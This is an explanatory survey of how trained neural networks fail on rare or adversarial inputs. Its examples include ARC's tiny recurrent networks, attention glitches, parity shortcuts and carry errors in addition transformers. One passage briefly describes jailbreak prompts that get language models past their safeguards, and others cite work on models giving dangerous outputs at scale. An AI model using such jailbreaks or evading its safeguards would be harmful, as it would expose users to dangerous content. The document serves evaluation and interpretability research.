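# What the failures of trained neural networks reveal about the algorithms they learned

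## How a network can have almost no loss and still fail

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which training tunes on examples until the outputs are correct. Many trained networks score almost perfectly on their task but still give wrong answers on some inputs, and a deliberate search can often find such inputs quickly. Nobody writes the procedure that a trained network follows. It is encoded in the weights, which are unlabeled numbers, so wrong answers are one of the few outward signs of what the procedure is. A wrong answer might come from a small error in an otherwise correct computation, or it might mean that the network is doing something else entirely.

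### What a network is made of

*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) defines a neuron, the basic unit of a network, as a function that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed "activation function" to the sum. In a ReLU neuron, this function leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative sum with zero. Neurons that share the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

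A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time, applying the same weights at each step to the new item and to its own previous output, the hidden state. Transformers, which underlie language models such as GPT-3, process the positions of a text in parallel. Their attention heads carry information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give to the others and adds up their information in those proportions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analyses this architecture.

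The last layer computes one number, called a logit, for each possible answer, and the answer with the largest logit is the network's output. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

*AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), includes a network small enough to follow by hand. Its task is to find the position of the second-largest number in a list, which for a list of two is the position of the smaller number. The network is recurrent, with two ReLU neurons in its hidden state and ten weights in all. ARC's researchers worked out one set of weights by hand. With these weights, the two neurons hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀) after the first number, x₀, and ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁) after the second, x₁. The logit for "first" is the first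 neuron minus the second, and the logit for "second" is the reverse. On the input 3, 1, the hidden state goes from (3, 0) to (0, 2), the logits are −2 and 2, and softmax gives "second" a probability of about 0.98. These weights pick the smaller number in every pair of unequal numbers.

ARC also trained a network of exactly this shape in the ordinary way. It gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong, even though ten weights are enough for a perfect solution.

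### Loss is an average

Training adjusts a network to reduce a single number, the loss. For tasks with a fixed set of answers, this is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. The loss is 0 if that probability is 1, about 0.02 if it is 0.98, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01.

Petersen and Zech distinguish two averages of the loss. The empirical risk is the average over the training examples, and training reduces it directly. The risk is the average over the whole training distribution, which is the source of the examples and determines how often each kind of input appears. A network that has only memorised its examples has a low empirical risk but a high risk, and an ordinary test on fresh examples reveals this. Rare failures are harder to catch because they can persist when both averages are low.

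Suppose a network gives the right answer a probability of 0.01 on one input in 10,000 and is certain and correct on all the rest. Its loss on the bad input is about 4.6, so its average loss is about 0.00046. A second network that gives the right answer a probability of 0.99954 on every input has the same average loss but never errs. An engineer who watches only the average loss can't tell whether a network is slightly unsure on every input or confidently wrong on a rare one.

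A small error rate can also mean a very large number of errors. For example, a classifier might have to decide whether a string of 40 brackets is balanced, meaning that its brackets all pair up, each opening bracket with a later closing one. There are 2⁴⁰ such strings, about 1.1 trillion, so a classifier that gets one in 10,000 wrong makes about 110 million errors. Only about 6.6 billion of the strings are balanced, so a program that always answers "unbalanced" would already score 99.4 percent. If the 110 million errors all fell on balanced strings, the classifier would miss one balanced string in sixty, and its overall accuracy would still be 99.99 percent.

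Whether one error in 10,000 matters in practice depends on how often people use the system. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that current language models are trained to minimise an expected loss, which leaves room for very bad outputs on a few rare inputs, and that large-scale use can make improbable events certain to happen eventually. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model may look safe in a small trial and then give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

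### Three kinds of failure

An in-distribution failure is a wrong answer on an input that the training distribution can produce, however rarely. The one pair in 13,000 is an example, and so are the 110 million bracket strings if the training data was a random sample of all bracket strings of length 40. More training data would eventually have included each of these inputs, and the network's mistakes on them would have increased the loss.

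An out-of-distribution failure is a wrong answer on an input that the training distribution does not produce, such as a string of 60 brackets for a network trained only on strings of 40. The loss does not measure performance on such inputs, because it is averaged only over inputs from the training distribution.

An input is rare only relative to a particular source of inputs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that a shift in the input distribution can make rare inputs much more likely, especially when an adversary chooses the shift. For example, ordinary users might almost never type a particular "jailbreak", a prompt written to get a language model past its safeguards, but once the prompt circulates, its rarity in ordinary use no longer protects the model.

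Tiny changes to ordinary inputs can also make a network fail. Petersen and Zech set three conditions for this kind of adversarial example: the changed input lies within a small distance of the original, a person would put both in the same class, and the network classifies the original correctly but the changed version incorrectly. In their example, a network labels a photograph of a panda a wombat after someone adds almost imperceptible noise. Image researchers usually use "adversarial example" in this narrow sense, but the broader meaning covers any input that someone finds or builds to make a network fail.

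An adversarial example is an input that a classifier gets wrong even though it is close to one the classifier gets right. This definition doesn't depend on how probable the input is, so adversarial examples can occur inside or outside the training distribution. Petersen and Zech place the noisy panda outside, because it is no longer a photograph, although a person recognises it easily. A classifier can therefore be right on every image the distribution can produce and still have adversarial examples outside it. Perfect accuracy inside the distribution rules them out only if every input outside it is nonsense to a person, because then those inputs have no right answer. A classifier that makes errors inside the distribution may have adversarial examples there too, if some of those errors are close enough to inputs it gets right.

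### Random testing and deliberate search

Random testing draws inputs from the distribution and counts the network's mistakes. Deliberate search uses information about the network, or about similar networks, to look for inputs on which the network is likely to fail.

Random testing takes many trials to rule out rare failures. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) stress in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that a tester needs at least 1/ε trials to be confident that a failure rate is below ε. If a maker of self-driving cars considered one accident to outweigh 100 million faultless miles, for example, it would have to drive at least 100 million test miles before release. Even 1/ε trials is too few for high confidence. A network that fails on one input in 10,000 has a 37 percent chance of passing 10,000 random tests without a mistake, and reducing that chance to 5 percent takes about 30,000 tests.

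Uesato and colleagues then measured how much faster a search finds failures than random testing does. They trained agents to keep a simulated humanoid on its feet and to drive a simulated car without hitting a wall. A separate network learned from records of the training runs which starting conditions tend to end in failure. Half-trained agents fail far more often than finished ones, so the records contained plenty of failures to learn from, but the method assumes that the finished agent fails in related ways. The search drew many starting conditions and ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk. For the humanoid, finding one failure took a median of 110,000 episodes with random testing and 33 with the search. For the car, it took 1,000 with random testing and 5 with the search. Training the humanoid agent had taken 300,000 episodes, and at a failure rate of one in 110,000,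 a random tester would need about 330,000 more for a 95 percent chance of seeing it fall at least once.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took images of handwritten digits and made every pixel lighter or darker by the same amount, choosing whichever direction raised the loss. The change was a quarter of the range from black to white, which leaves the digits legible to a person. A type of network that misclassifies about 1 percent of unaltered digits misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. Random noise is much less effective because some pixel changes raise the loss and others lower it, so their effects tend to cancel. Networks trained on images with added random noise still misclassified 86.2 or 90.4 percent of the deliberately altered digits, depending on the type of noise.

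Finding a failure by search proves that failures exist but doesn't show how common they are. Importance sampling can estimate their frequency by correcting for how the search chose its inputs. If the search draws a certain input 1,000 times as often as the original distribution would, the tester counts a failure on it as a thousandth of a failure. Wu and Hilton tried this on small transformers with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a network would choose one particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the next in a text, an event with a true probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They established the true values with about 4.3 billion random samples, then allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the network, too few for random sampling to catch the event except by luck. Importance sampling gave clearly better estimates than random sampling.

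A search that finds no failures shows much less than one that finds some. Parulekar and Liu report that, for the rarest tokens, searches through possible inputs often find no trigger and so estimate the token's probability as zero even though it does occur. Another approach is to extrapolate from a small test. Jones and colleagues measure how likely each query in a test is to produce the unwanted behaviour, then use the growth of the highest values to forecast the risk across up to a thousand times as many queries. The forecast does not supply the failing inputs needed to study the procedure that causes the failures.

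### What it means to say that a network learned an algorithm

An algorithm specifies an answer for every input of its task, so claiming that a network has learned one means predicting the network's answer on every input, including untested ones. One wrong answer refutes the claim, at least in its strict form, even if a million right answers support it.

The intended algorithm is the procedure that gives the right answer on every input of the task, and the learned algorithm is whatever procedure the trained weights implement. The two agree on every pair in ARC's hand-built network but not in the trained network. The statement "this network picks the smaller of two numbers" is therefore false of the trained network, although it holds for 12,999 pairs out of 13,000.

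That verdict may seem pedantic, and it is reasonable to defend a weaker claim, provided the exceptions are stated in advance. "It recognises balanced brackets, except where it does not" is true of any network. A weaker claim is useful if it specifies the range of inputs it covers and, ideally, the kind of input the network will get wrong, because finding mistakes elsewhere would then disprove it.

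Refuting a claim about how a network works does not establish what the network does instead. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that image classifiers, despite high test scores, had not learned the concepts that determine the right label. They said the networks had built a "Potemkin village", a façade that holds up on natural data but fails on improbable inputs. This is one of several interpretations. The five views below are compatible, since a single network may fail on different inputs for different reasons.

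1. The network carries out the right algorithm with slightly imprecise numbers, and it fails where a small imprecision is enough to tip the answer.
2. The network carries out a different procedure, which happens to agree with the intended algorithm on most inputs.
3. The network relies on patterns that really do predict the right answer in the data, but that people do not use.
4. The network represents more features, or properties of the input, than a layer has dimensions, and it fails when the overlapping features disturb one another.
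5. Failures have general causes, which affect trained networks whatever algorithm they have learned, and so a failure reveals little about the algorithm.

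## First view: the right algorithm, carried out imprecisely

A calculator with eight digits gives 0.33333333 for one third and 0.99999999 for three times that. Its method of division is sound, and the error comes from limited precision. On the first view, many failures of neural networks are like this. The weights implement the intended algorithm with small errors, and the answer is wrong only where those errors are enough to change it. If so, networks should fail when two answers are nearly tied, or when the input is so long that many small errors add up.

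### A network with ten weights

The trained two-number network in *AlgZoo*, which ARC published in January 2026, is small enough to check this prediction completely. It has two hidden neurons, A and B, which both start at zero. For each number x in the list, the network updates them by the rule

new state = ReLU(W_hh · old state + W_hi · x),

where W_hi contains two weights and W_hh four. After the second number, the last four weights, W_oh, convert the state into the logits for "first" and "second".

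Multiplying everything that flows into a neuron by a positive constant, and dividing everything that flows out of it by the same constant, changes no answer. ARC's researchers used this freedom to set the two input weights to +1 and −1. After the first number, x₀, the neurons then hold A = ReLU(x₀) and B = ReLU(−x₀), so A stores a positive number and B stores the size of a negative one. The second number, x₁, changes them to

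A′ = ReLU(x₁ − pA + qB) and B′ = ReLU(−x₁ + rA − sB).

In the trained network, p and s are positive and at most 1, while q and r are at least 1. A′ raises the logit for "first" and lowers the logit for "second", and B′ does the opposite. The logit for "second" minus the logit for "first" is therefore Δ = βB′ − αA′, where α and β are positive. The network answers "second" when Δ is above zero, and it should do so exactly when x₀ is larger than x₁.

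Each neuron is either at zero or above it, which divides the possible pairs of numbers into six regions. In every region Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with both coefficients positive. Working them out from the formulas gives:

| x₀ | x₁ | Active neurons | a₀ | a₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | below p·x₀ | B′ | βr | β |
| positive | between p·x₀ and r·x₀ | both | αp + βr | α + β |
| positive | above r·x₀ | A′ | αp | α |
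| negative | above s·x₀ | A′ | αq | α |
| negative | between q·x₀ and s·x₀ | both | αq + βs | α + β |
| negative | below q·x₀ | B′ | βs | β |

The network always answers correctly where only one neuron is active. In the top row, for example, x₁ is less than p·x₀ and p is at most 1, so x₁ is the smaller number. Since r is at least 1, Δ = β(r·x₀ − x₁) is positive, and the network answers "second" regardless of the exact values of the weights. The same reasoning applies to the other three regions with one active neuron.

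The two regions where both neurons are active contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the correct answer switches. The network's answer switches where a₀x₀ = a₁x₁, so the two lines coincide only if a₀ and a₁ are equal. In the trained network, a₀ and a₁ match to about 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹).

The error rate follows from this mismatch. If a₀ is larger by one part in 2,048, the network switches its answer along the line x₁ = (1 + ε)x₀, where ε is 1/2,048. This line makes an angle of about ε/2 radians with the correct line, x₁ = x₀. The network errs in the two slivers between the lines, one where both numbers are positive and one where both are negative. Together they take up an angle of about ε out of the full circle's 2π. ARC draws both numbers from a standard normal distribution, so every direction from the origin is equally likely. The error rate is therefore about ε/(2π), or 1 in 13,000, which is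 very close to the rate ARC measured.

The pair 2, 2.0005 lies in such a sliver. The first number is smaller, but Δ is about +0.0005 times a₁, so the network outputs "second". All its errors are on pairs like this, where the two numbers have the same sign and differ by less than about one part in 2,000.

### Exact weights in the same network

The weights that ARC's researchers set by hand get 3, 1 and every other unequal pair right. In them, p, q, r and s all equal 1, and the output weights are +1 and −1. On the near tie 2, 2.0005, they give A′ = 0.0005 and B′ = 0, and the network correctly answers "first". Because p and r are both 1, the region between p·x₀ and r·x₀ has no width, so only the safe regions are left.

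Many other settings are just as good. The table shows that a₀ equals a₁ in both middle regions if α(1 − p) = β(r − 1) and α(q − 1) = β(1 − s). Any weights with the right signs that satisfy these two equations solve the task perfectly, and the trained weights very nearly satisfy both. If the two neurons have about the same influence on the output, changing r and s by roughly a thousandth each would satisfy them exactly. The best evidence for the first view in this network is that a perfect solution with the same structure is so close to the learned one.

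ARC's next network has four hidden neurons and 32 weights, and it finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5 percent accuracy. Checking every linear region separately would no longer count as an adequate explanation by ARC's standards, so the researchers used approximate symmetries among the weights to reduce the number of cases. Their analysis let them construct an improved version by hand that is 99.99 percent accurate, which removes about 149 of every 150 errors.

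The evidence is weaker here than for the ten-weight network. The improved version still makes mistakes, and we can't tell from its accuracy how far the trained weights were from it. ARC's researchers say they "more-or-less" understand the network fully, though they add that this is less clear than for the smaller one. They have no comparable account of their 432-weight network, which is right 95.3 percent of the time on lists of ten.

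### Why training stops short

The two equations confine the perfect solutions to a thin surface in the space of all possible weights. Training changes the weights in finite steps, and they will end up near the surface instead of on it unless the loss pulls them in very precisely.

The pull toward perfect balance is extremely weak. If a₁ is 10, a perfectly balanced network gives the right answer on the pair 2, 2.0005 a probability of 0.501, and the slightly unbalanced one gives it 0.499. Their losses are 0.691 and 0.696. Such pairs turn up once in 13,000, so correcting all of them would reduce the average loss by less than a millionth. If Δ were 10(x₀ − x₁) everywhere, doubling the output weights would change no answers, but it would raise the probabilities the network gives them and cut the loss by about 0.02, which is tens of thousands of times as much as correcting those pairs would.

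The pull toward a perfect solution also weakens as the network gets closer to one. Near a minimum, a smooth loss rises with the square of the distance, but this network's error rate is proportional to the mismatch. A mismatch ten times smaller would cause a tenth of the errors but only a hundredth of the extra loss. ARC also trained its networks with a little weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so the weights that minimize the training objective may not lie exactly on the surface of perfect solutions.

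In this example, being exact barely lowers the loss. Exactness can also raise it, as Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) found in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*. Their strings consist of some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s, such as *aaabbb*. The network reads one symbol at a time and predicts the next. Once the first *b* has appeared, the rest of the string is determined, including where it ends, so a network that can count will predict it all correctly.

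The researchers used a small LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network whose gates control its memory by multiplying the contents by numbers between 0 and 1. They built one by hand that adds 1 to its memory for every *a* and subtracts 1 for every *b*. It predicts correctly for strings of any length. To preserve the count, the gates must be practically at 1. The function that computes them approaches 1 only for large inputs, so the hand-built network has weights of 127 and more.

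They then trained networks of the same size in 3,360 configurations and kept the one that did best on held-out strings. The longest training string had 21 *a*'s. The chosen network handles every string up to 72 *a*'s and fails at 73, where it predicts the end of the string one *b* too early. It fails because one component of its memory, which rises with the *a*'s and falls with the *b*'s as a counter should, doesn't quite reach 73 and then drops slightly below zero before the end. An imprecise counter should fail this way, with a small error at each step that eventually adds up to a whole symbol.

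These failures have almost no effect on the network's loss. In the training distribution, each string has a 70 percent chance of growing by another pair of symbols, so strings with 73 or more *a*'s make up about one in 200 billion. The perfect network and the chosen one have the same cross-entropy loss on the training data, 0.358. A network trained for longer, without a stopping rule, reached a lower loss of 0.357, but its accuracy on the test strings was 65 percent, compared with 77 percent for the chosen network. The perfect network predicts the true probabilities, but the training data is a finite sample, so a network that fits the sample's chance variations can get a lower loss on it.

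Penalties on large weights, which engineers add to make networks simpler and more reliable, make the problem worse. With the mildest penalty on squared weights that Lan and colleagues tried, the lowest total they found near the exact network was 37,200, compared with 42 near the chosen network. They also mention a proof by El-Naggar and colleagues (2023) that in simple recurrent ReLU networks, the type that ARC uses, the common losses do not have their minimum at the weights that count exactly.

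A different objective reverses the ranking. The "minimum description length" of a network is the number of bits needed to write down its weights plus the number needed to encode the data with its help. A weight of 127 takes fewer bits to write down than one of 0.731. On this measure, where lower is better, the exact network scores 3,920 and the chosen one 5,880. However, the objective has no smooth slope for ordinary training to follow. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) therefore used an evolutionary search in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, and their small networks often solved such tasks perfectly, with proofs that cover inputs of any length.

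The comparison of objectives covers the loss only around particular networks, so an exact network with small weights and a low penalty might exist elsewhere. The paper acknowledges this gap.

### Attention over long inputs

In the tasks so far, exact weights exist but training doesn't find them. Exact weights may not exist for a transformer that must pick one item from a list of any length. An attention head distributes its attention with softmax, which never gives any position zero attention. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that the attention therefore spreads more and more thinly as the input grows.

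The core of the proof is a bound on the attention a head can give to any single item. Suppose a head scores n items, and all the scores lie between m and M. In the softmax formula, the numerator for one item is at most e^M, and the sum that divides it is at least n·e^m. The attention on any single item is therefore at most e^(M − m)/n. If the range of scores stays fixed while n increases, this bound shrinks towards zero, even for the item the head is supposed to pick.

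In a standard transformer, the scores stay within a fixed range however long the text is, because there are finitely many different tokens, each layer is a continuous function, and attention only takes averages. At some length, the network can no longer distinguish a list with one large number among many copies of a smaller one from a list of the smaller one alone, so it must get one of the two wrong.

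How soon this matters depends on the range of the scores. Veličković and colleagues fed about 4,000 tokens of computer code to Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, and found an average range of 5.7 across its heads. At that length, a head with this average range can give a single token at most about 7 percent of its attention. The widest range was 14.8, and the limit starts to constrain such a head only beyond two million tokens. The theorem guarantees that heads eventually fail, but for some heads this may happen only in texts far longer than any the model will ever read.

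In a small experiment, the researchers trained a network with one attention head to name the label of the highest-priority item in a list. The training lists had 5 to 16 items, each with a priority between 0 and 1 and one of ten labels. Accuracy fell quickly as the lists grew, from 98.6 percent with 16 items to 89.7 percent with 128, 53.8 percent with 1,024 and 12.4 percent with 16,384, which is not much better than guessing.

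Thinly spread attention is probably not the only cause, because the top priorities are also closer together in longer lists. The two highest are 1/17 apart on average in a list of 16, and 1/16,385 apart in a list of 16,384, so a slightly inaccurate score can put the wrong item first, much as in ARC's network. Sharpening the attention when it was too diffuse raised accuracy only from 53.8 to 57.7 percent with 1,024 items and from 12.4 to 14.0 percent with 16,384. The researchers warn that forcing the head to choose its top-scoring item outright would reduce accuracy, because that item is sometimes the wrong one. Both faults are still a lack of precision, since the head approximates the maximum with slightly wrong scores and a selection that is too soft.

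### Remembering one bit

The largest set of experiments on such errors concerns a task with no borderline cases. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on strings of instructions, each followed by a bit. "Write" stores its bit, the random bit after "ignore" has no effect, and after "read" the network must produce the most recently stored bit. In the string "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read", the right answer is 0. A transformer only needs to find the latest "write" and copy its bit, and the researchers prove that two layers with one head each are enough.

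Their standard network had six layers and 19 million weights. The training strings had 256 instructions each, about 80 percent of them "ignore". On 1,000 new strings from the same source, containing 26,508 reads, almost every network that had finished learning made no errors. The researchers then tested the networks on strings with 98 percent "ignore", which require keeping the bit for a long time, and on strings with 10 percent, which contain many writes. The transformers made scattered errors on both kinds. The number of errors varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data.

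Liu and colleagues call these tests out-of-distribution, but the training distribution can produce every one of these strings, so strictly the errors are in-distribution failures. Such strings are very rare, though. By a rough calculation, fewer than one training string in 10¹⁷ would contain as few writes and reads as a typical string from the 98 percent test, so the 160,000 strings used in training will almost certainly include none.

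An LSTM with 133,000 weights learned the task from a twentieth of the training data and made no errors on any of the tests in all 100 runs. One likely reason LSTMs succeed here, even though their counts drift, is that a single bit has only two values. The memory can drift a little and still be clearly on the right side of zero, whereas a count has no such margin.

The researchers trained 10,625 transformers in search of a remedy:

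- Adding the rare kinds of string to the training data worked best by far. In 6 of 25 runs they then found no errors at all.
- More training data of the original kind, longer training and larger networks helped much less, and sometimes improved one test at the expense of the other.
- Randomly blanking out half of the input representation during training reduced errors on the 98 percent strings about a hundredfold.
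- Penalising diffuse attention reduced errors about tenfold.

Apart from the added rare strings, nothing removed the errors completely.

Part of the explanation is the same thinning of attention that Veličković and colleagues describe, and another part resembles the balance between a₀ and a₁. Liu and colleagues analyse a single head that receives each token's position as a steadily increasing number. A certain product of the head's position weights must be exactly zero for it to find the latest "write" in strings of every length. If the product is slightly positive, the most recent token eventually attracts the attention whether or not it is a "write", and if it is slightly negative, an old "write" can receive more attention than a new one. The effect grows with the square of the length, so a tiny deviation that causes no errors in training strings determines the answer in long ones. In one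 test, a head trained on strings of 500 tokens found the right "write" early in a string of 834, but its attention then began to drift, and by the end it attended entirely to tokens that carry no information about the bit.

Liu and colleagues call lapses of this kind "attention glitches" and suspect that they cause some of the reasoning errors of large language models. They gave several models of the time, with up to 20 billion weights, the same task in everyday words, in which Alice turns a light on or off and Bob eats fruit. Accuracy fell as the stories got longer. Glitches would produce this pattern, but the researchers didn't trace the errors to attention inside the models, and they say that doing so is far beyond the scope of their paper.

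### When an approximation becomes a different algorithm

Almost any network that scores well could be called an imprecise version of the right algorithm, but the first view would explain nothing if the label were used that loosely. A high score doesn't justify the label, because a network that always answers "unbalanced" scores well on random bracket strings without counting brackets.

There is also no natural threshold between carrying out the right rule imprecisely and following a different rule. If the ratio of a₀ to a₁ in the ten-weight network rose gradually from 1 + 1/2,048 to 2, the network would compare a multiple of x₀ with a multiple of x₁ at every point, and nothing would change abruptly. At 2, it would answer "second" whenever twice the first number exceeded the second, and it would get about one pair in ten wrong. Most people would call that a different rule.

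We can settle particular cases by asking how much the network would have to change to work perfectly. The ten-weight network needs only two changes of about a thousandth, and it seems unreasonable to say that such a small change replaces one algorithm with another. Nobody has shown that a similar repair exists for the trained counter. The hand-built LSTM lies in a different part of the weight space, and Lan and colleagues could not tell what two of the three components of the trained memory do. The trained counter's range supports the first view, because it counts correctly to more than three times the length of the longest training string, which a memorised list of lengths would not allow. However, the researchers chose this network from thousands of candidates for its performance on strings with 22 to 71 *a*'s, which makes its success up to 72 less impressive. It fails at 73, just beyond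 that range, though this may be a coincidence, since the longest of those strings counted for very little in the choice.

No change to the weights can make attention accurate over lists of unlimited length, so the first view needs a limit on length. A head might find the maximum of up to 100 numbers, except when the largest are nearly equal, but no softmax head in a standard transformer finds the maximum of every list.

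Comparing a network with a single ideal version of the algorithm can also mislead. A transformer can solve the flip-flop task by attending only to the latest "write", but Liu and colleagues point out that attending equally to every "write" with the correct bit is just as valid. Their ordinary trained networks spread attention over many positions and heads, which looks nothing like attending only to the latest "write", even when every answer is right. Even the ten-weight network differs from its hand-built counterpart. After the second number, the hand-built network never has both neurons active at once, but the trained network does on every near tie, and its answer then depends on the balance between them.

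The ten-weight network is close to 50–50 on every pair it gets wrong, as we would expect if its comparison were imprecise. But when Liu and colleagues penalised diffuse attention, some heads put nearly all their attention on the wrong "write", usually an early one, so blurred attention doesn't explain their errors. Such a head might have learned to attend to the latest "write" but represent positions inaccurately, in which case its errors should become more common as strings get longer. Or it might have learned to favour early writes, which often gives the right answer by luck because there are only two possible bits. Then it should also fail on short strings in which the first and last writes store different bits.

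## Second view: a different procedure that agrees on most inputs

On the second view, many failures occur because the network has learned a shortcut, a procedure that agrees with the intended algorithm on most training inputs but not on all inputs, and it fails where the two disagree. An attention head that favoured early writes, for example, would be following the wrong rule, and more precise weights wouldn't make it reliable. If a network has learned a shortcut, it should fail on kinds of input that a person can describe without mentioning the weights, such as strings with very few 1s or sums with a run of nines. It may also be confident when it is wrong, because the shortcut may give a clear answer on those inputs.

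### Odd or even

In the parity task, a network reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports after each bit whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The obvious method stores one bit and flips it at every 1. A recurrent network can do this for strings of any length, but a transformer with eight layers can't take 40 such steps one after another. Before their flip-flop study, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, described a faster method that a transformer can use:

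1. An attention head attends equally to every position so far, which gives the proportion of 1s.
2. The proportion and the position together give the number of 1s.
3. The neurons after the attention head look up whether that number is odd or even.

After the fifth bit of 01101, for example, the proportion is 0.6, the count is 3, and the table entry for 3 is "odd".

The table is the weak point because it needs a separate entry for every count, since ReLU neurons have no built-in way to alternate between odd and even. One of the paper's lemmas shows how to build an entry from four neurons whose combined output is 1 close to a particular value and 0 from halfway to the next value onward. A count without an entry produces no useful signal, however many other entries are correct.

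Liu and colleagues trained transformers on random strings of 40 bits. Only about one in 5,500 such strings has fewer than 9 or more than 31 ones, and fewer than one in 700,000 has at most 5 or at least 35. Training runs used between 600,000 and 5 million strings, so the most extreme counts would appear at most a few times. The transformers did very well on new random strings, but their accuracy fell as the number of ones moved away from 20. It also dropped sharply on strings longer than 40 bits. An LSTM made no errors in any of these tests.

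The transformers did worse on low counts than on high ones. This at first seems to count against the explanation, because every string passes through low counts near its start, which makes them common in training. The researchers suggest that the networks had tied each count to the positions where it usually occurs, so that six 1s was familiar after 12 bits but not after 40. Training with randomly shifted positions made the networks much better at low counts, as we would expect if this were true.

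Liu and colleagues inferred the counting from the networks' failures rather than tracing it inside them, and the inference is fairly strong. A network that flipped one bit at every 1 would have no special difficulty with rare totals. If the fault were imprecise averaging, as in the first view, the network should also confuse neighbouring counts in the middle of the range.

The researchers also changed the procedure by training a transformer to write down its current answer after every bit. They biased its attention towards recent positions so that each answer could depend mainly on the previous answer and the new bit. This transformer stayed accurate on strings with unusual proportions of 1s and on longer strings. Writing down the answers without the bias did not improve accuracy on longer strings, presumably because the network could ignore the written answers and keep counting. The step-by-step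 method is slower because it does not process the bits in parallel.

This paper uses "shortcut" more broadly, for any method that needs far fewer layers than the string has symbols, even one that is always right. Liu and colleagues prove that, for any fixed length, exact shortcuts exist for every task that a finite-state machine can perform. Counting therefore computes parity correctly if the table is complete, but gives wrong answers when training leaves gaps in it.

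The transformer's design does not make the failure on long strings inevitable either. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) proves that a four-layer transformer can compute parity at every length using a single way of encoding positions. The numbers that encode a position grow without limit along the string, so the network's attention scores are not confined to the fixed range that the theorem of Veličković and colleagues relies on. However, the proof sets the weights by hand, and ordinary training might not find them.

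### Adding from the left

Addition gives a clearer case, because researchers have studied the networks' internals as well as their mistakes. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) analyses a transformer with one layer and three attention heads that adds two five-digit numbers. The network reads a question such as 54321+77779= and has to produce the six digits of the answer from left to right, whereas people start with the units because a carry can change every digit to its left.

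For a digit in the middle of the answer, each head collects one piece of information:

- One head adds the two digits in the same column and drops any carry.
- Another finds whether the next column to the right adds up to at least 10, exactly 9, or less.
- The remaining head finds whether the column after that adds up to at least 10.

There are 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations, and Quirke and Barez suggest that the neurons after the heads store the right digit for each, though they did not test this. They tested the heads by replacing each one's output with its average. On sums without carries, this raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7 for the head that adds the column, but only to 0.08 for either of the others. Computing the first two digits of the answer uses more of the network, and the researchers did not work out how.

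Columns that add up to exactly 9 are hard because they send a carry to the left only if they receive one from the right. Columns that add up to 10 or more always send a carry, and those that add up to 8 or less never do. With a run of nines, a digit can therefore depend on a column any distance away, but this network checks only two columns. It can compute 45 + 55 = 100, where the carry passes through a single nine, but not 555 + 446 = 1001, where the carry from the units has to pass through two.

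| | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 + 0 | 5 + 4 | 5 + 4 | 5 + 6 |
| Total of the column alone | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Correct digit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Checking two columns | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Checking one column | 0 | 9 | 0 | 1 |

The units give 1 and a carry. The tens sum to 9, and the carry turns this into 0. For the hundreds, the tens sum to 9 and the units carry, so the two-column rule adds 1 and correctly gets 0. For the thousands, the rule uses only the hundreds and tens. Both sum to 9, and neither produces a carry by itself, so the rule adds nothing and the answer comes out as 0001.

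The simpler rule in the last row of the table adds 1 only if the neighbouring column reaches 10 by itself. It gives 0901, the same answer that *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) reports for the one-layer network. The two papers thus describe different procedures, and a single wrong answer seems to support the simpler one.

The two-column rule, however, is the better description. In the later paper, a one-layer network got 12,621 of a million five-digit sums wrong, or 1.26 percent. On random sums, the one-column rule would fail about 17 percent of the time and the two-column rule about 1.35 percent. If the test contained extra carries, the one-column rule would do even worse. The one-column rule would also get 45 + 55 wrong, but Quirke and Barez found that their network has a low loss on such sums. 0901 may come from a different network or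 be only an illustration.

Quirke and Barez predicted from the procedure that long runs of nines would cause errors, then confirmed it by experiment. This supports the second view more strongly than an explanation fitted to known failures would. A second network, with a different random start and training method, had the same weakness.

### What a second layer changed

Adding more of the rare strings to the training data was the best remedy for the flip-flop networks, but the same approach did not work for the one-layer adder. When Quirke and colleagues gave the adder more sums with long carries, it learned faster but ended with the same loss. Extra attention heads did not help either. The smallest network with a much lower loss had two layers of three heads each. A gap in the training data can explain the parity failures, but the one-layer adder seems to lack the steps it needs to carry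 out the whole procedure.

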